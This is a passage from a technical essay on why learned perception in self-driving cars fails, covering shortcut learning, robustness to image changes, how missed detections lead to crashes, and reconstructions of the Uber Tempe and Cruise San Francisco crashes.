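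The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported a similar problem in production cars in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It used a pedestrian dummy to test automatic emergency braking in three models. According to the magazine Safety+Health, two models repeatedly struck the dummy and the third struck it in one run. On an unlit road with high beams on, the first two slowed substantially for a dummy dressed in black. IIHS concluded that clothes meant to make people visible to drivers may hide them from the braking system. Its earlier research found that such systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, so they can be worth having and still fail to protect a road worker in a reflective jacket. The cause may be the training data, as in Koopman's example, or how the sensors respond to reflective material under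 headlights.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

If everything yellow in the training images is a road sign, colour is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine whether the label is correct. The chest drain is another shortcut. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists imaging artefacts specific to one hospital among the shortcuts that cause such failures in medicine.

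A shortcut can be invisible to people looking at the images. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* tested networks that sort photographs of the retina into seven categories. The diabetic retinopathy images came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, and the other six categories came from collections 512 pixels wide. Width alone was enough to tell whether an image belonged to the diabetic category for 11,221 of 11,223 images. Developers usually resize images before training, but resizing can leave differences in fine texture that a network could use. The researchers discovered the problem by checking where their images came from, then rebuilt the dataset. Testing on held-out images from the original pool could not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut worked on those images too.

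D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a network might rely on a shortcut. One is that the shortcut improves average performance. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. Because their judgement can reflect information that is not in the photograph, a network that uses the ink will score better than one that ignores it. Training on more data of the same kind would only reinforce the network's reliance on the ink.

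In other cases the picture contains everything needed to get the answer right, but many different networks score equally well and only some of them use the right features. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. Both $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 20$ give growth of 0.25 a day, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 53% in the second. Both solutions fit the early data equally well, so which one a fitting program returns depends on its starting point.

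To see whether this happens in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which had first learned from a much bigger collection. They then ran stress tests with distorted images and with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

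| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The distortions are at the benchmark's highest intensity. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, compared with half a point on ordinary images. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones. Still, the accuracy drop shared by all the copies is far larger than the differences between them, so choosing the best seed would not make ResNet-50 robust to pixelation. The larger network lost less accuracy, but its copies also varied more on the stress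 tests than on ordinary images.

The copies differed more on individual images than you would expect from their average accuracy. Two ResNet-50s with almost the same accuracy gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical networks intended for real use. They trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Scores varied more between the copies than they had on the standard test. Two copies had almost equally well calibrated risk predictions for the four camera types in the training data but behaved quite differently on the new one.

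In a language experiment, the team measured reliance on a shortcut directly. They trained 100 networks to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then compared each network's tendency to link "she" to an occupation with the share of women in that occupation in US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the networks. All the networks had the same training data, so the differences in how strongly they used the shortcut must come from their random seeds.

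D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the model's intended use. One kind changes a single example in a way that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. Of the tests they describe, this comes closest to measuring instance-level reliability.

### Small changes in the scene

A system is *brittle* if a small or unfamiliar change in its input sharply reduces its performance. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives examples of inputs that exposed this problem in the vision systems of the time, such as a motorcycle lying on its side, lane markings partly under snow and a traffic sign behind a branch. She argues that people use experience to fill in the hidden part of a sign, while these networks only match patterns in the pixels.

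*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports the effects of adding random noise to the camera images of simulated cars. In one simulator, a network completed every run without noise and 86% with it. On a second platform, success fell only to 98%. Even successful runs were less steady, and on the first simulator the measure of jitter rose from 2.8% to 44.8%. The score of a separate network, which labels every pixel as road, car and so on, fell from 0.66 to 0.43.

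Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, looked at a single object, a stop sign. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drove a simulated car towards the sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five existing detectors on its camera images. They calculated the distance the car needs to stop as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

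where $s$ is the speed in kilometres per hour, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second, this comes to about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A safe approach required the five detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within stopping distance, and to stay there.

They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, which gives $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used harsher conditions. Many runs were safe, but fog, darkness and obstructions caused long delays:

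| Conditions | Confidence at stopping distance | Distance at which confidence reaches 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, sign fully visible | above 0.75 | before stopping distance |
| Clear, ambulance partly covers sign | about 0 | about 14 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance partly covers sign | about 0 | about 13 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree partly covers sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear, sign's colours and texture altered | 0.40 | about 8 m |

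An ambulance in front of a sign makes the sign hard for people to see too, so the altered sign is better evidence of brittleness. In that run, the weather and the sign stayed the same and only the distance changed. Average confidence still fell from about 0.65 at 35 metres to 0.15 at 32, enough to turn a likely detection into a miss, then rose to 0.70 at 23 and fell to 0.42 at 17.

Vassilev and colleagues also made two runs with a real, human-driven car while a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. At 10 miles per hour, the average confidence rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign, but at about 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering. At 25 miles per hour, the average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors failed to detect the sign, so their agreement was not evidence of safety.

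The study doesn't give an overall failure rate, and the researchers chose the cases in the table to illustrate problems. The detectors had learned from general photographs, not driving data, and the simulator's weather is simplified. However, the rainy scenarios used the stopping distance for a dry road, and would have been harder to pass with the 51 metres needed on wet asphalt.

### Deliberately altered signs

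Other researchers alter signs on purpose to see whether an attacker could fool a car. Cummings describes a 2017 experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made a vision system misclassify it as a speed limit sign. Such results came mostly from neural networks used in academic research, and it was unclear how far they applied to cars on sale.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models from best-selling US brands. They chose attacks that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and had worked on networks other than the ones they were designed for. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, vehicle and the network used to design the attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

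That 6.67% is 2 out of 30, but the results varied so widely that the average is of little use to a driver of an affected car. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, including one attack whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar networks.

Wang and colleagues think the low overall rate is partly due to memory. The commercial systems they studied remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If it succeeds independently with probability $p$ at each of $n$ moments, it hides the sign with probability $p^n$, which is only 12% for $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$. An attack that shows a fake sign has to succeed only once, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and the same memory then makes the false sign persist longer.

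When the team accounted for memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. But the $p^n$ calculation assumes that failures are independent. Memory doesn't help if the system misses the sign at every distance for the same reason, as detector B does with yellow raincoats. The study covers driver-assistance systems, not robotaxis, and only two kinds of sign.

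### Training for the worst group

Developers who know which groups are at risk can change what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which group $g$ has weight $p_g$, its share of the data. Worst-group training minimises the largest group loss instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. *Beyond Metadata* calls GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, the standard form of this objective. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians in the training data appear by day and 10% at night, and developers can choose between two detectors with these miss rates:

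| | Day | Night | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 1% | 12% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Best worst group | 2.5% | 5% | 2.75% | 5% |

Average training selects the first detector, and worst-group training selects the second. If the second detector's miss rates by day and by night stay the same, it will miss at most 5% of pedestrians under any mix of the two. A fleet that drove only at night would miss 5% of pedestrians with the second detector and 12% with the first.

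GroupDRO usually gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high. At each step, the program multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If we treat the first detector's miss rates as losses and set $\eta = 1$, equal weights for day and night become about 0.47 and 0.53 after one step. The program then updates the network with these weights, so night images gradually gain influence.

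In this example, improving the result at night lowers average performance by 0.65 percentage points, but such a drop is not inevitable. Underspecification means that several networks may have the same average accuracy but treat a subgroup differently. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to choose a better network without lowering average accuracy.

A harder problem with worst-group training is that developers must know the groups. If nobody has labelled yellow raincoats, missing everyone who wears one hardly changes the daytime miss rate, so worst-group training is no more likely than ordinary training to correct the problem. *Beyond Metadata* mentions methods that need fewer labels, such as giving extra weight to examples the network finds hard or retraining only its last layer. But hard examples include mislabelled ones. In the limb X-rays, 40% of the images with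 degenerative disease were originally labelled normal, and worst-group training could focus mostly on fitting those mistakes.

When a group is very small, a large network may memorise its few training images. The group's training loss then falls to nearly zero while its miss rate on new images stays high. Developers therefore have to measure the worst group's miss rate on separate data, and they need enough labelled examples for both training and measurement.

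### What a certificate guarantees about one image

Some methods can prove that a particular answer will not change if the image changes slightly. If a classifier $f$ has a *certified robustness radius* of $r$ at image $x$, then

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le r$$

where $\delta$ is any change to the pixel values and $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is its size, often the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Unlike a test with a few noisy images, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose.

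One widely used method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to thousands of copies of the image and takes the classifier's most common answer as the result. If that answer wins with probability $p_A$ above one half, the radius is at least

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, this gives 0.58, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In practice the program estimates $p_A$ from the copies, so the certificate holds with high statistical confidence and not with certainty. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

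A radius of 0.58 is small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and making each one brighter by one step on the usual 255-step scale is a change of size $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.5. Nobody would notice the difference, but the change is well outside the certified radius, and fog usually changes the pixels by far more. Some certificates cover specific changes such as rotation, but each applies only to the kinds of change its designers described mathematically.

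The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Detector B could miss someone in a yellow raincoat and still have a large certified radius around that image, which would guarantee that it keeps missing them under any change within that radius. Researchers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified to a given radius. This is again an average over a test set, and computing it requires true labels, which a car does not have for the images it sees on the road.

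## How a perception error becomes a driving error

A miss rate or a robustness certificate describes a detector's output for one image. A moving car takes several images a second, and its software processes each output further before braking, which removes some errors and makes others worse.

### From detection to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead. The detector marks her position in each new camera image or lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser light). A tracker matches the new detections to earlier ones, so the software can treat her as one moving object and estimate her speed. Trackers usually keep an object for a short time after the detections stop, and wait for more than one detection before accepting a new object, so a miss or false alarm in a single image often has no effect. But if the detector misses the pedestrian from the start, the tracker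 has no object to keep. The tracker can also lose her or match her to the wrong object, which makes her estimated speed wrong even if the detector found her every time.

The prediction module then predicts each tracked object's path, often using its type as a guide. Some classification errors are harmless here, because a motorcycle and a bicycle in the same lane will probably both continue along it. But if the software classifies the pedestrian as a parked car, it will predict that she stays where she is.

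Many perception errors do not change the planner's decisions. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020) of Intel argues that a sensing error should count as a failure only if it could lead to a crash. For example, missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road would not change how the car drives. Weast also considers a sensor that detects an object in 59 of 60 frames. By his definition, it has failed only if the car needed to react in the missing frame.

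*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test for a car following another vehicle. A distance error matters if the true gap is shorter than the safe following distance but the perceived gap is longer. If the safe distance is 60 metres and the true gap is 55, the car still brakes when it perceives a gap of 58 metres, but not when it perceives 63. Failing to detect the vehicle ahead counts as perceiving an infinite gap.

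False alarms are less dangerous on a motorway. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a phantom obstacle would cause a serious rear-end collision only if it persisted for more than a second and made the car brake hard the whole time. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm would cause such a collision only if the following car were less than 20 metres behind.

A car's stopping distance limits how long a perception error can last before it does harm. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, ignoring any delay before braking. If it fails to detect a pedestrian at 50 metres but starts braking at 30, the error does no harm. If it starts braking at 10 metres, it hits her at about 26 km/h.

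### Ten frames of the same pedestrian

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% per frame, and the car captures ten frames of a pedestrian while it still has time to stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is $0.1^{10}$, or 1 in 10 billion. If the frames are fully correlated, so that the detector either finds her in all of them or in none, the chance is 1 in 10.

Real failures lie between these extremes. In a simple model, the detector misses 10% of frames overall, but after each miss it has a probability $c$ of missing the next frame too. The chance of ten misses is then $0.1 \times c^9$:

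| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 5,120 |
| 82% | about 1 in 57 |
| 90% | about 1 in 26 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 10 |

The 82% is a rough estimate from real data. Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on 25,200 frames from 1.4 hours of driving recorded by Lyft. They found three misses that could have led to a collision with severe or fatal injuries. These lasted 17 frames in total, an average of 5.7 each. In the model, the average run of misses lasts $1/(1-c)$ frames, which gives $c \approx 0.82$. Three misses are too few for a precise estimate, but independent misses at a 10% rate would have lasted 1.1 frames on average.

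A detector can miss a person in several frames in a row because the cause, such as a low sun or a dirty lens, lasts that long. A faster camera adds frames but also makes neighbouring frames more alike, so the extra frames help less than might be expected. The model also uses the same $c$ for every person, so it underestimates the risk from a detector like B, which misses the same people in every frame.

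### From errors per hour to crashes per hour

Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel Labs and Mobileye, used a simple model to calculate how rare perception errors must be for a car to meet a safety target. A crash requires a perception error and a dangerous traffic situation at the same time. If the two are independent, the crash rate is

$$\lambda = \lambda_p \, p_S$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the rate of perception errors and $p_S$ the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a crash. The mean time between failures (MTBF), with crashes as the failures, is $1/\lambda$.

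They estimated $p_S$ from HighD, a collection of 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind could reach it in under five seconds. This applied 30.8% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h. Weighted by how much driving takes place at each speed, the average is

$$0.234 \times 0.308 + 0.640 \times 0.176 + 0.126 \times 0.115 \approx 0.199$$

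The paper gives this average as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range, but its results use the correct figure, 0.199. An MTBF of $10^6$ hours therefore requires fewer than $10^{-6}/0.199 \approx 5 \times 10^{-6}$ severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. The paper's introduction rounds this to "below $10^{-5}$" without a unit. The unit matters because the Lyft recordings have 18,000 frames per hour, so $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour allows only one severe miss in 3.6 billion frames.

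PointPillars fell far short of this target. Its 17 bad frames in 1.4 hours come to 12.1 per hour (the paper mistakenly says per second). Multiplying by 0.199 gives 2.4 serious crashes per hour, or about one every 25 minutes. German drivers have a severe accident on the motorway about once every 130,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues chose an academic detector with a single sensor and a recall of about 90% to illustrate the method, and they expect commercial systems to do much better.

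The calculation treats every frame as a new situation. If the three misses count as three errors instead of 17, the crash rate falls to one about every 2.3 hours. The harm depends on how long a miss lasts and when it happens, so neither count is quite right. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead for a fifth of a second, with five seconds to spare, will normally detect it in the next frame and brake. The model counts this as a crash, so it probably overstates the danger of short misses. Oboril and colleagues plan to add the duration of errors to the model.

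Errors and dangerous situations are also probably not independent, since heavy rain can make a detector miss more vehicles and make drivers brake more often. This dependence can raise the crash rate to at most about five times what the model predicts. At that limit, every severe miss would happen in a dangerous situation, and the crash rate would equal the rate of severe misses.

Other assumptions are harder to quantify. The model covers only misses in motorway lane-following, with a planner that makes no mistakes. The Lyft recordings are not from motorways, because Oboril and colleagues found no large enough public motorway dataset. HighD contains recordings of human drivers, who may get into dangerous situations more or less often than automated cars. The required rate is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

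Even a mean time between failures of $10^6$ hours may not satisfy the public. Weast points out that a million cars on the road at this level would together have one crash every hour.

### How reliable are human drivers?

In the US, about one person dies per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, human drivers make roughly one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, a reliability of 99.99999999%. By comparison, a detector with 99.9% recall seems far too unreliable.

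But the human figure counts only fatal errors. If a driver runs a red light and hits nobody, the estimate treats the decision as correct. Weast puts the chance of a human driver causing an injury accident at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. At 30 mph and 100 decisions per mile, that is one injury accident per 150 million decisions. Counting injuries instead of deaths therefore makes human drivers look about 67 times less reliable.

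The number of decisions per mile is also a guess. If it is 10 instead of 100, the same death rate means one fatal error per billion decisions. Crashes per hour or per mile are a more reliable comparison because anyone can count them without defining a decision.

The comparison with detectors also counts human errors that did harm but detector errors that may not have. PointPillars missed about 10% of objects, but its severe misses affected only 17 of 25,200 frames, or 0.07%. Assuming that misses are independent from frame to frame can also make a poor detector look as good as a person. Under that assumption, a detector with 90% recall has a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing an object in all of ten frames, the same as the human estimate.

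### When small driving errors compound

A network that controls the car can cause further perception errors by its own actions. Suppose it learned by copying recordings of good human drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. If it drifts slightly to one side, the camera's view differs a little from those in the recordings, which makes another steering error more likely. Engineers call this compounding error. It arises in *closed-loop* operation, where the system's actions change what it senses next.

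The cost can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose the network makes a mistake with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, for as long as it stays in familiar situations. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step has a cost of 1. A mistake at step $t$ of a drive with $T$ steps then costs $T-t+1$, so as long as $\epsilon T$ is small, the expected cost is about

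$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

If the network can always recover within $k$ steps, each mistake costs at most $k$ and the expected total is at most $k \epsilon T$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $k = 10$, the results are:

| Length of drive | Never recovers | Recovers within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 steps | 5 | 0.1 |

On a drive ten times as long, a network that can't recover from its mistakes accumulates a hundred times as much total error, while one that can recover accumulates only ten times as much. Both networks would have the same error rate in a test on recorded human driving, because the recordings never include what happens after a network's own mistakes.

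Closed-loop training aims to teach recovery. In a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the student network drives while an expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The student then learns to match those actions. Ordinary imitation minimises the average difference between student and expert over the situations $s$ that the expert visits, and DAgger minimises it over those that the student visits:

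$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}[L(s)] \quad \text{becomes} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{student}}[L(s)]$$

If the student drifts towards the kerb, its training data will include the expert's correction. The total error then grows roughly in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert can recover from the student's mistakes with little further error.

Rowe and colleagues use a version of DAgger in their self-play system. The results given earlier were for a planner that scores many candidate paths and chooses one. They also tested a simpler planner that produces a single path, again in the HUGSIM simulator, where higher scores are better:

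| Difficulty | Copies human driving | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| Medium | 8.0 | 38.8 |
| Hard | 11.5 | 13.1 |
| Extreme | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| Average | 20.7 | 33.2 |

The average rose by 12.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the planner with many candidates. A planner that compares several paths may already avoid some of the mistakes that closed-loop training would correct. As before, most of the gain came from medium scenarios, and none came from extreme ones.

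Besides training in a closed loop, the self-play student in this table learned from a different teacher and in many more simulated situations. The earlier finding that self-play kept helping after plain copying stopped improving results is clearer evidence of compounding error, because both students in that comparison had the same teacher.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed what the software did. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph, and the software tracked her until the crash. A test that asked only whether the sensors had found an object would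 have counted her as detected. The problem was that the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
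| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and its likely goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only from their observed movement and only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman as one.

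An accurate prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its increase at 5 m/s² each second.

The software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked for a false alarm or the human operator took over. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

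Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay without relaxing that limit would therefore have helped little. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

The unstable classifications were a perception error, presumably by a learned component. Discarding an object's history each time its classification changed was a design choice, as were the rules for emergency braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In a closed-course reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, a standard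 Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

The NTSB also found organisational failures. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road, although it had the means. The pedestrian also contributed by crossing in front of an approaching car, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. But Uber knew that people crossed streets this way and trained its operators for it.

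Uber's record before the crash gave little warning. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and the Uber vehicle struck something in only two of them. In most of the others, another vehicle hit the Uber car. These totals could not show how the software would handle a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

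Uber later replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed. The company reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay suggests that Uber fixed this case, but its engineers knew about the case when they made the changes, so the result doesn't show how well the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians.

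### San Francisco, 2023: moving again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, both hired by Cruise and its parent company, General Motors.

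The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal and crossed the Cruise car's lane. While she was in that lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. The prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

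A human-driven Nissan was approaching her in that lane. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. However, the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so these predictions did not make the car slow down. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later and threw her towards the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise software soon lost track of her and then classified her only intermittently.

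The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet in front of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have prevented the impact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and struck her at 18.6 mph. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Exponent found that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

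Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that made the car continue after the impact. The software failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and misjudged the car's position. It classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and a front wheel had run over her. It relied on tracking from just before the collision, when the car's body was partly blocking the lidar's view of her.

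The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled over to the side of the road, following its procedure for reaching a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, while her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It eventually stopped the car because her body was making a wheel slip, which it treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

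Better tracking might have prevented the dragging. A rule that kept the car still after a collision until a person had assessed the scene would also have prevented it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval before moving from Cruise's remote staff, who connected only when it was already pulling over. Such a rule would leave more cars standing in traffic, and San Francisco officials already objected to Cruise vehicles blocking roads and emergency crews. But staying still unnecessarily usually causes only a delay, which is less serious than killing somebody under the car by moving. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system could cause this harm while working as designed.

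Cruise handled the aftermath badly. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to show the officials the full video and wait for questions, so its representatives did not mention the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise staff were preoccupied with correcting media reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident.

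The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The department claimed that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic review could not establish which version the department saw. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the officials who attended the meetings.

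## Detecting and covering a failure while the vehicle is moving

A car on the road has no labels to show which pedestrians its detector has missed. If it could still detect that its perception was failing in a particular case, it could slow down or get help from a person, and rare failures would do less harm. But it has to detect the failure using its own sensors and software, which may be the parts that are failing.

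### Confidence scores and calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each object they report. A typical classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$ and converts the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1:

$$c_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ is 1 during training. The confidences add up to 1 across the listed categories, so an object that belongs to none of them can still receive a high confidence for one.

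For these scores, calibration means that a share $c$ of the answers with confidence $c$ are correct. To measure how far a network departs from this, developers often sort its answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence.

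Calibration is therefore an average too. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects, each with 95% confidence. Of the 900 reports made in ordinary light, 891 are correct, and of the 100 made with a low sun ahead, 59 are correct. The total is 950 correct reports, so the detector is perfectly calibrated overall. But with the sun ahead, 41% of its reports are wrong, rather than the 5% implied by its stated confidence.

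Developers can correct a network that is overconfident overall by raising $T$ after training. With two categories, $T = 2$ turns a confidence of 99% into 91%. This would not help in the example, because all 1,000 reports have the same confidence, so any new $T$ would change them all equally.

These calculations leave out missed pedestrians. A detector discards candidate objects whose confidence is below a threshold, so a pedestrian it misses either had a score that was discarded or never received one. Developers can lower the threshold to detect some of these pedestrians, but the detector will then raise more false alarms.

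### Unfamiliar inputs

A separate program can check whether an image is unlike the training images, a task that researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method flags an image if the network's highest confidence is low. Other methods flag images on which several networks disagree, or measure how far the network's internal signals are from those of the training images. One common distance is

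$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of internal signals for image $x$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those signals over the training images of one category. The program finds the nearest category and flags the image if $d$ is above a threshold.

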